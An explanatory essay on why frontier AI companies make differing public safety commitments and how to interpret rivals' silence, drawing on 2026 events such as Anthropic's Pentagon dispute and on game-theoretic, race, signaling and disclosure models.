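# Why AI companies differ in their public safety commitments, and what their rivals' silence shows

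## The companies, their promises and the kinds of silence

The companies that train the most capable AI systems make public safety promises about what they will not let customers do with a model, which dangers they will test for, and when they would hold a model back. The promises vary by company, and so does how much a company gives up to keep them. On many questions, one company states a position while its rivals say nothing, and employees, officials and commentators have to infer what the rivals think.

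Observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same silence. In early March 2026 the US Department of Defense was threatening to blacklist Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for refusing to lift two limits on military use. Several of Anthropic's investors kept quiet. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, took this as a failure of support, noting that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic, had declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with the defense secretary. Yet one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence, and another feared that speaking up would inflame the dispute. Silence alone therefore could not show whether an investor had deserted Anthropic or was doing what it wanted.

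### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The companies below are frontier developers, or close enough that their promises, or lack of them, matter to the rest.

| Company | Who owns it | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026; the founders keep a majority of the votes, and a trust elects most of the directors | Access to its Claude models, mainly for businesses and programmers |
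| OpenAI | Private investors, Microsoft among them, under a nonprofit foundation | ChatGPT subscriptions and advertising; access for developers |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company | Alphabet lives mostly on advertising and cloud computing; the Gemini models feed both |
| Meta | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
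| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Elon Musk's SpaceX | Subscriptions to its Grok models, the social network X, renting out computing power |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders | Software and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Public shareholders | Retail and cloud computing |
| Mistral (France) | Private investors | Models and services for businesses and governments |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Alibaba, a listed e-commerce group | Cloud computing, with the Qwen models as a draw |
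| DeepSeek (China) | Private; an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Low-priced access to its models |
| Z.ai (China) | Public shareholders in Hong Kong | Models for businesses and programmers |

Most of these companies have business ties to their rivals. Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, as Albergotti noted. Alphabet and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares when it went public, and Anthropic runs some of its models in a data center it rents from xAI. So when Google or Amazon says nothing about Anthropic, it is silent as an investor and supplier as well as a competitor, and its reasons may have little to do with safety.

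### Five kinds of promise

Public commitments come in five kinds: limits on use, conditions for pausing or withholding a model, promises to test, promises to disclose, and support for laws. Companies have made them since at least 2023, when the White House collected a set of voluntary ones. Keeping a commitment of any kind can mean giving up money, customers or freedom of action, or giving up almost nothing.

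A limit on use bars customers from doing certain things with a model, and a red line is a limit the company means to keep no matter who asks. Anthropic's best-known red lines rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost a $200 million Pentagon contract in 2026 for holding to them. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons still permits many military uses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, recounts how reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke no red line because a human had made the final decision.

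Companies usually set out their conditions for pausing or withholding a model in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Under Meta's framework, the company will stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk if it cannot bring the risk down. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve such frameworks as of December 2025, found conditions for halting development in eight of them and for halting deployment in nine. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

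Keeping a pledge of this sort takes time and may lose a company customers. In late November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next Claude model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using any new model to improve later ones, and that it wanted other developers to slow down too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because any lost sales would come months later and many things affect a share price on a single day.

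Companies that promise to test their models commit to looking for dangerous abilities, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Microsoft, for example, promises to rate a model's risk in each area it tracks as low, medium, high or critical, and to consider the rating when choosing safeguards. Testing takes expert staff, computing power and some weeks before a launch. A company that finds a dangerous ability also has to do something about it or explain why it did not, which a weak test lets it avoid. It therefore matters that only seven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, to avoid underestimating them.

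Disclosure is cheaper to carry out and harder to take back. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. Such documents hand material to competitors and critics, and anything a company says in public may turn up in court. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, observed that the plaintiffs had built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. (The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain competition.)

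Unlike the other promises, a law would bind a company's rivals as well. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, in one of several competing declarations by technology executives that Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares. A company that gets such a law can no longer change its mind, and it may make enemies in government or among its partners. But a company that already does what a law would require has the least to change, and some proposals fall mainly on others. In the same statement, for example, Amodei asked for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers catch up. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would also affect companies unequally. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports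 that it has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. Anthropic announced standing access for outside evaluators in September 2026, so it would have less to change than a company that starts from nothing.

### The forms of silence

A company is silent when it could have given a statement, signature, document or answer but did not. A company that nobody asked, or that had no occasion to speak, has not been silent in any sense worth interpreting.

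A missing signature is the most noticeable kind of silence, but it is also among the easiest to misread. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered signatures for a letter in favor of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios named Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as signers, but not Anthropic. Three days later, Amodei issued a statement on testing and Chinese models that stopped short of supporting a blanket ban on open weights. Anyone who took Anthropic's absence as a wish to outlaw open models would have been wrong, at least about its public position.

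An employee's signature can also mislead readers about a company's position. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's chief scientist signed a letter on pacing AI development on the same day that Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom." The signature shows what one senior scientist thought, but Meta as a company had not signed anything.

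In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The three Chinese firms may still face safety requirements, since the institute's reviewers thought their grades largely reflected the regulation they work under in China. The reviewers also faulted the firms for leaving safety to the government.

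Some companies also leave safety surveys unanswered. The same institute surveyed nine companies on topics such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered; Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The companies that answered have better overall grades than those that did not, though Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are almost level. This is partly because taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators on which the institute grades companies.

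A company may also decline to comment while a rival takes a stand. In February 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were at odds over "all lawful use" of Anthropic's models, Google declined to comment on its own talks with the Pentagon and xAI did not respond to several requests for comment, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Their positions differed. A source said xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Officials were confident that Google would follow, but people familiar with the talks said this was much less certain. By May, Google had agreed to "any lawful purpose," as the officials had expected, Fortune (2026) reported, though its refusal to comment in February had given no indication that it would.

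A statement without action is the hardest kind of silence to recognize, because the company has spoken but has not taken the step that would give its words effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, accused Anthropic of this in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. The head of its federal affairs team said that certain ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on slowing development, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for. The omission fits both accounts, but novelty becomes a less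 plausible explanation the longer the ideas are left out.

Openly refusing a commitment is different from staying silent about it. In September 2026, when other executives were calling for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to ensure that its own technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Critics may think this a poor answer, but they can argue with the reason and hold Meta to it later. Counting Meta among the silent companies would omit that information.

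Companies that stay silent in public can still act elsewhere. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy criticized industry leaders for staying silent about the government's treatment of Anthropic. Yet trade groups representing Google, Apple and others had urged President Trump to reconsider, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026), and Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief under its own name supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency court order. A trade group lets a company take a position without using its own name. Lobbying can be even harder to detect. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve an executive order on the oversight of powerful models. One of those people said that OpenAI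 had supported the order.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about one another. The plaintiffs in the slowdown case, which ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also covered, accuse companies of colluding, and a cautious lawyer might well advise a client to say nothing about a competitor's proposal. If a company kept silent on that advice, an observer could not infer its view of safety from the silence.

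A company's silence has effects whatever the reason for it. During the Pentagon dispute, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They said this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand." TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the passage. If the employees were right, a company that privately agreed with Anthropic but said nothing was weakening both Anthropic's position and its own.

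### What makes a practice an industry norm

People who interpret silence often want to know what the industry considers acceptable. An industry norm is a practice that most firms follow, expect others to follow, and think others may blame them for dropping. The expectation and the prospect of blame distinguish a norm from a common habit, such as giving models version numbers. If a developer stopped doing that, customers might grumble, but no rival would accuse it of failing the industry.

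A technical standard is a written specification, usually from a recognized body such as the International Organization for Standardization, that is exact enough for an auditor to check compliance. A standard can exist for years while hardly anyone follows it. A norm may have no agreed wording. A law binds the companies it covers whether or not they approve of it or expect their rivals to obey, and the state punishes companies that break it.

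One practice can pass through several of these conditions. Publishing a safety framework began as one company's policy, when Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined the pledge later. By the end of 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks, some of them from the later joiners. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write such a framework, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it. Once such a law is in force, publishing a framework no longer shows much about what a company believes it owes to anyone, because the company would have to publish it anyway.

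Counting documents therefore cannot show that a norm exists. In late 2025, two thirds of the frameworks contained conditions for halting development, but within months four of the leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. The criticism on record came from outside the companies, from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, one of whom complained of a "moving goalpost." Evidence of a norm would be a rival objecting to the retreat, or a company keeping its pledge because it expected rivals to object.

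## Models of why competing firms promise different things

A developer that accepts a costly commitment while its rivals do not may lose customers to them, so its choice can depend on what it expects them to do. Economists and political scientists have modeled several reasons why one firm might promise more than another. It may trust its rivals more, have a longer lead over them, want outsiders to recognize it as careful, or want rules that will hurt its competitors.

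### When a rival's promise matters

In each game, two firms must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to commit to a safeguard such as holding back any model that fails a safety test. Each cell in the tables gives the firm's payoff and then its rival's. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and include profit and anything else the firm's leaders care about.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by holding out, whatever the other does:

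| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival commits | Rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm holds out | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival commits. Committing brings 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. Holding out brings 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1. Holding out is better by 1 for every value of p, so both firms hold out and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both committed.

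In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each firm would rather commit, provided the other does too:

| Assurance game | Rival commits | Rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm holds out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival commits with probability p, committing averages 4p and holding out averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Committing is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be greater than 2/3. A firm that is 60% sure its rival will commit holds out, and one that is 70% sure commits.

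A rival's announcement can change p, the probability the firm assigns to the rival committing, but not the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firm does better by holding out whatever p is, even if it fully believes its rival's promise. In the assurance game, the same promise can raise p above 2/3, the point past which committing is the better choice, but only if the firm has some reason to believe it. A rival that intends to hold out would gain from promising falsely, because it gets 3 if the firm commits and only 2 if the firm does not.

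Identical firms with identical beliefs make the same choice in both games, so firms that promise different things must differ in their beliefs or their payoffs. Suppose one firm in the assurance game sells to businesses that pay extra for safety, so that committing alone brings it 1 instead of 0. It then needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will commit. If each firm thinks the other is 60% likely to commit, this firm commits and the other holds out. The other firm should also commit once it sees a commitment it believes, because committing then brings it 4 and holding out brings it 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would hold out and get 4. How a rival responds to a visible and believable commitment is therefore good evidence of which game the two are playing.

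*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, generalizes this calculation. It identifies five things that make a firm more willing to cooperate: more trust that others will, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. Trust is p, and the other four are the payoffs in the table. In the assurance game above, changing any one payoff by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-point change is never enough to make a firm commit, but a two-point fine for holding out alone turns the game into an assurance game in which a firm commits if it is more than 50% sure its rival will.

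If a firm gets two points for committing alone, it commits only if it thinks its rival probably will not, so a rival's promise makes it less inclined to commit. The stable result is that one firm commits and the other does not. This is the only version of these games in which identical firms go on promising different things. Something like this could happen if there were enough safety-conscious customers to support one careful developer but not two.

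Askell and her colleagues thought that one-off games like these make cooperation look harder than it is, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and retaliate. They also doubted the common assumption in talk of AI races that the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also profit from speed without racing to the bottom on safety, and they argued that the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive. But real companies often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word, particularly when the promise was vague, which makes cooperation harder.

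### How danger changes the game

The payoffs in these tables are invented, so one could object that nobody knows which table fits AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead derive the game from assumptions about profit and danger. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, g, between those extremes. Whenever the more advanced firm has more capability than safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

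The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with a single number, the effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing ahead. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and unconditional racing are stable, as in the assurance game.

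In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to make the leader race unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

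Both firms in the model face the same danger and know how large it is. Real developers disagree about its size, which alone could lead them to make different promises. A company whose leaders think the danger is low would see nothing to gain from a mutual slowdown, while one whose leaders think it is moderate would want a slowdown if it could count on the others. Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about rivals' talk of "doom," taken at face value, suggests that Meta is closer to the first view. The model also ignores harm to anyone other than the two firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took these wider losses into account.

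Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and reacts. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. At high levels, it can last however long discovery takes, because the danger deters cheating.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older and much-cited paper, models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

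A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses its level of safety, s, by weighing a better chance of winning against a greater risk of disaster. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean less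 safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every column. With five teams, halving the enmity lowers the risk to 20%, 44% and 45%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

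Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can take full precautions when it is far ahead of the runner-up, but it cuts them when its lead is short. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. Teams that don't know even their own capability have no particular reason to think they are behind or under threat. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

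Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that transparency helps, but their firms can watch each other and stop cooperating if one cheats. The teams in the older model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so they use information only to judge how much risk to take. Transparency about current capabilities may therefore be useful when companies can hold each other to an agreement and harmful otherwise.

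Other simplifications matter more for the study of promises. Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they set aside, including enmity that differs from one pair of teams to another, uncertainty about safety levels, and a race that unfolds over time. Their model also has no customers, employees, courts or governments, and no stage at which a team could announce its precautions and win trust. It can explain why a company takes fewer precautions when a competitor is close behind, but not why the company would publish a promise about them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game that offers some support for the importance of position in the race. Players' choices varied with their place in the race and their opponent's behavior, though the researchers had not planned those analyses in advance.

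### What a costly promise reveals

A promise can also show customers, employees and officials how careful a company is, which they cannot observe directly. Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth 4 to a firm. Promising to test every model costs a careful firm 2, because it would run most of the tests anyway. The same promise costs a careless firm 6, because it would have to hire testers and delay its launches. The careful firm gains 2 by promising and the careless firm would lose 2, so only the careful firm promises, and outsiders can trust the promise.

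Now suppose the promise lowers each firm's payoff by only 1, perhaps because it is so vague that any testing would satisfy it. Both firms promise, and outsiders learn nothing. The reward also shrinks, because people who hear the same promise from everyone judge each firm by their opinion of the whole industry. If half the firms are careful, that opinion might be worth 2 to each. The careless firm still gains by promising, as long as outsiders would think worse of it if it stopped.

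A promise is informative only if the reward for making it falls between its cost to the careful firm and its cost to the careless one. A promise that cost both firms 5 would be more expensive but no more informative, since neither would make it. So the size of a sacrifice is a poor guide to what it reveals. Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon contract is evidence that it is careful only if a less careful company, with the same reputation to gain, would have been less willing to take the loss.

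The timing of the cost matters too. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can make a threat or promise believable. The leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie their hands by making a public pledge that will be embarrassing to break. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

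Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the distinction combines two questions: when the sender pays, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four kinds of cost. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply all four to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
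|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building large testing facilities |
| Reducible | Now, but can earn it back through later conduct | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | Publicly committing to test models |

Most promises by AI companies are of the tied-hands kind. They are attractive to a sincere company, whose only burden is keeping its word. Whether they deter an insincere one depends on how likely it is to get caught. Suppose breaking a promise brings a penalty of 6. A firm that plans to break it and has a 50% chance of getting caught expects to lose 3, which is less than the 4 it gains from being thought careful, so it promises too. The penalty deters this firm only if the chance of getting caught is above 2/3. Standing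 access for outside evaluators raises that chance, so it can make a company's other promises more believable even if the evaluators never find a violation.

Quek's experiments suggest that people are slow to trust low-cost signals. All four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. Bluffing also seems more common than the theory allows. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, and Fearon called it a puzzle that the logic behind this result does not hold in every real case.

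A delayed launch is a clearer signal than a pledge, since the company loses sales while it waits. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* praises Anthropic for sending such a signal with Claude. By its account, Anthropic at first decided against releasing the chatbot and released it only after ChatGPT was out. A company without a product ready to sell loses little by waiting, though, so an outsider would need to know how ready Claude was to judge what the delay cost. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman quarreled over the report with Toner, who co-wrote it and was then on OpenAI's board, and allegedly tried to turn other directors against her.

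A promise that was sincere when a company made it can weaken over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways this could happen to a country that promises not to misuse powerful AI. The gain from breaking the promise may grow until the penalty looks trivial, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Both could happen to a company. For example, a penalty of 6 is enough to deter a company from breaking a promise to pause if it would gain 3 by doing so, but not if it would gain 10. Four leading developers have retreated from their pledges to pause, possibly because the gains from continuing had come to outweigh the embarrassment of retreating. Their retreat does not show that any of them was insincere at the start.

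### Burdening competitors

A company may also support strict rules because they will hurt its competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman set out this theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can pay at once, even if no rival goes out of business, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the large firm can raise its price or take some of their customers. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the large firm almost nothing.

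The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the large firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $6 to rivals' cost of supplying one more unit, and the market price rises by $2 as a result. The large firm gains if the rule adds $1 to its own average cost and loses if it adds $3. The price rises most when buyers have few alternatives and keep buying despite the increase.

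Safety testing fits this example imperfectly, because testing a model costs much the same however many people use it. A fixed cost like this burdens small firms most. A testing program that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that most earlier theory dealt with costs that rise with output, and work out when raising rivals' fixed costs is also profitable. Salop and Scheffman had already noted that higher average costs can drive some small firms out of the market and keep others from entering.

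A firm that pushes for strict rules also takes a risk. Puller (2006) studies how firms use innovation to influence regulation, and weighs the benefit of raising rivals' costs against a "ratchet" effect, in which a firm shows it can meet a higher standard and regulators may then impose it. A developer that volunteers for outside testing might therefore end up with a tougher law than it wanted.

Critics have accused particular AI companies of using safety rules in this way. The theory shows that the motive is possible, but a self-interested motive would not make a rule bad. Salop and Scheffman measure welfare as consumers' gains plus firms' profits, and find that it falls when a strategy raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive to buyers. That measure leaves out people who never buy the product but whom a catastrophe could harm. A testing law could protect them while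 also raising prices and burdening small developers.

### Telling the models apart

Several of these models can explain the same promise, so the useful evidence is conduct that only one of them predicts.

| Model | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A firm holds out even when it is certain that its rivals have committed |
| Assurance game | A firm commits once it has proof that its rivals will, and withdraws when they do |
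| Race model | A leading firm cuts its precautions when it learns that a competitor is close behind, whatever anyone has promised |
| Costly signaling | A firm loses interest in a promise once everyone makes it, and looks for one that careless firms cannot afford |
| Raising rivals' costs | A firm backs rules that cost its rivals more than itself, including rules that do nothing for safety |

A firm's support for a law is, on its own, weak evidence of its motive. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would want a law because it penalizes firms that don't commit, and a firm in an assurance game would want one because it guarantees that others will commit. A firm might also want the same law to burden its rivals. Signaling is the exception, because a law that makes every company do what one did voluntarily removes that company's distinction. A developer that campaigns to make its own practice compulsory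 is therefore unlikely to be motivated only by a wish to stand out.

The details of the law are better evidence of why a company supports it. A developer worried about a race needs the law to bind the companies that could overtake it and has little reason to care whether it covers small firms far behind, while a developer that wants to weaken small competitors needs the law to cover them. California requires only large developers to publish a safety framework, so a company's support for that requirement is poor evidence that it wants to weaken startups. The company could still be trying to burden a large rival that would have to do more to comply. A better test would be whether it also supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals.

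## Models of what a firm's silence reveals

A developer with a good safety record has a reason to publicize it, since customers and officials cannot see it for themselves. Some economists have concluded that a silent firm must therefore have something to hide. This inference holds under certain conditions, which AI companies meet only on some questions.

### How silence unravels

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it to buyers for free. If buyers know a product's quality, they pay a price equal to it, so a product known to be of quality 4 sells for 4. They pay a silent firm the average quality of all the firms they expect to be silent.

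| Firms that buyers expect to be silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Each disclosure lowers the average of the firms still silent, which pushes the best of them to disclose next. Eventually only firm 1 is left, and it gets 1 whether it discloses or not. Economists call this unraveling. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others published between 1978 and 1981.

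Now suppose that disclosure costs 1.1, perhaps because a firm has to pay for an outside test. Firm 5 keeps 3.9 if it discloses, more than the 3 it would get by staying silent. Firm 4 would keep only 2.9, so it stays silent at first. Once firm 5 has disclosed, the average of the other four is 2.5, and firm 4 discloses too. The remaining three firms average 2. Firm 3 would keep only 1.9 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as do firms 1 and 2. A buyer who assumed that every silent firm was as bad as firm 1 would be wrong about firms 2 and 3.

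The result also depends on buyers' initial expectations. If they had expected only firms 1 and 2 to stay silent, they would have paid a silent firm 1.5, and firm 3 would have disclosed to get 1.9. So even if disclosure costs the same in two industries, firm 3 may speak in the one where people expect middling firms to speak and stay silent in the other, because a norm of disclosure can make buyers think worse of silent firms.

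Complete unraveling requires that firms can prove what they disclose at little cost, that the audience knows each firm has the information, and that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. The audience must also be suspicious enough of silence, and Jin and her colleagues found in laboratory tests that people often are not. Jin and her colleagues also cite work by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo showing that studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and that moviegoers do not seem to fully allow for this.

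### Missing proof and missing information

A developer can prove that it has published a safety framework or that an outside evaluator has tested its model, but it can't prove in advance that it would refuse a demand from the Pentagon. A rival that would give in could also say it would refuse, so a company gains little credibility by saying so and loses little by keeping quiet. The unraveling argument is therefore more useful for interpreting a missing framework or an unanswered survey than for guessing what a company thinks of a competitor's stand.

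A firm may also have nothing to disclose. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that any given firm has never measured its quality. Firms 1 and 2 can then stay silent even if they have measured theirs, because buyers may think they haven't. About 70% of silent firms will not have measured their quality and will be worth 3 on average, while the rest will average 1.5, so buyers will pay a silent firm about 2.6. Firm 3 would still disclose its quality if it knew it.

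Jin and her colleagues cite a model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Similarly, an AI developer that never tests whether its model can help build a biological weapon has no alarming result to conceal. Once it publicly promises to test, outsiders know that a result should exist and can ask for it.

### When a firm does not know what its audience wants

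The models so far assume that all buyers want high quality, but on many questions about AI, a company's audiences want opposite things. A strict limit on military use may please safety advocates and anger defense officials, and the company may not know whose opinion will matter more to its future.

Finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng model why firms stay silent in a paper they summarize in *Silence is Safest*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In their model, firms dislike risk and do not know what their audience wants. Together, these conditions lead firms with extreme information to stay silent, while firms with middling information disclose.

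An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI companies. Suppose five companies hold positions on military use ranked from 1 (accepts every lawful use) to 5 (refuses most uses), and each can prove its position by publishing its contracts. Safety advocates value a company at its position number, and the government values it at 6 minus that number. Each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the advocates will matter more, through the customers and employees they influence, and a 40% chance that the government will.

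A cautious company will accept a lower average result to reduce its risk. Here it subtracts from the average 0.15 times the variance, which measures how spread out the possible results are.

| Company's choice | Result if advocates matter more | Result if government matters more | Average | Worth to a cautious company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose position 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
| Disclose position 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.66 |
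| Disclose position 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Disclose position 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.20 | 3.06 |
| Disclose position 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.40 | 2.82 |
| Stay silent | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.93 | 2.92 |

In the last row, both audiences expect companies 1, 2 and 5 to be silent, so they guess that a silent company's position is 2.67, the average of the three. Their expectation is correct because companies 3 and 4 do better by disclosing than the 2.92 they would get from silence, while the other three would do worse by disclosing. Silence is safe because it groups the most accommodating companies with the most resistant one, so neither audience forms a strong opinion of any of them.

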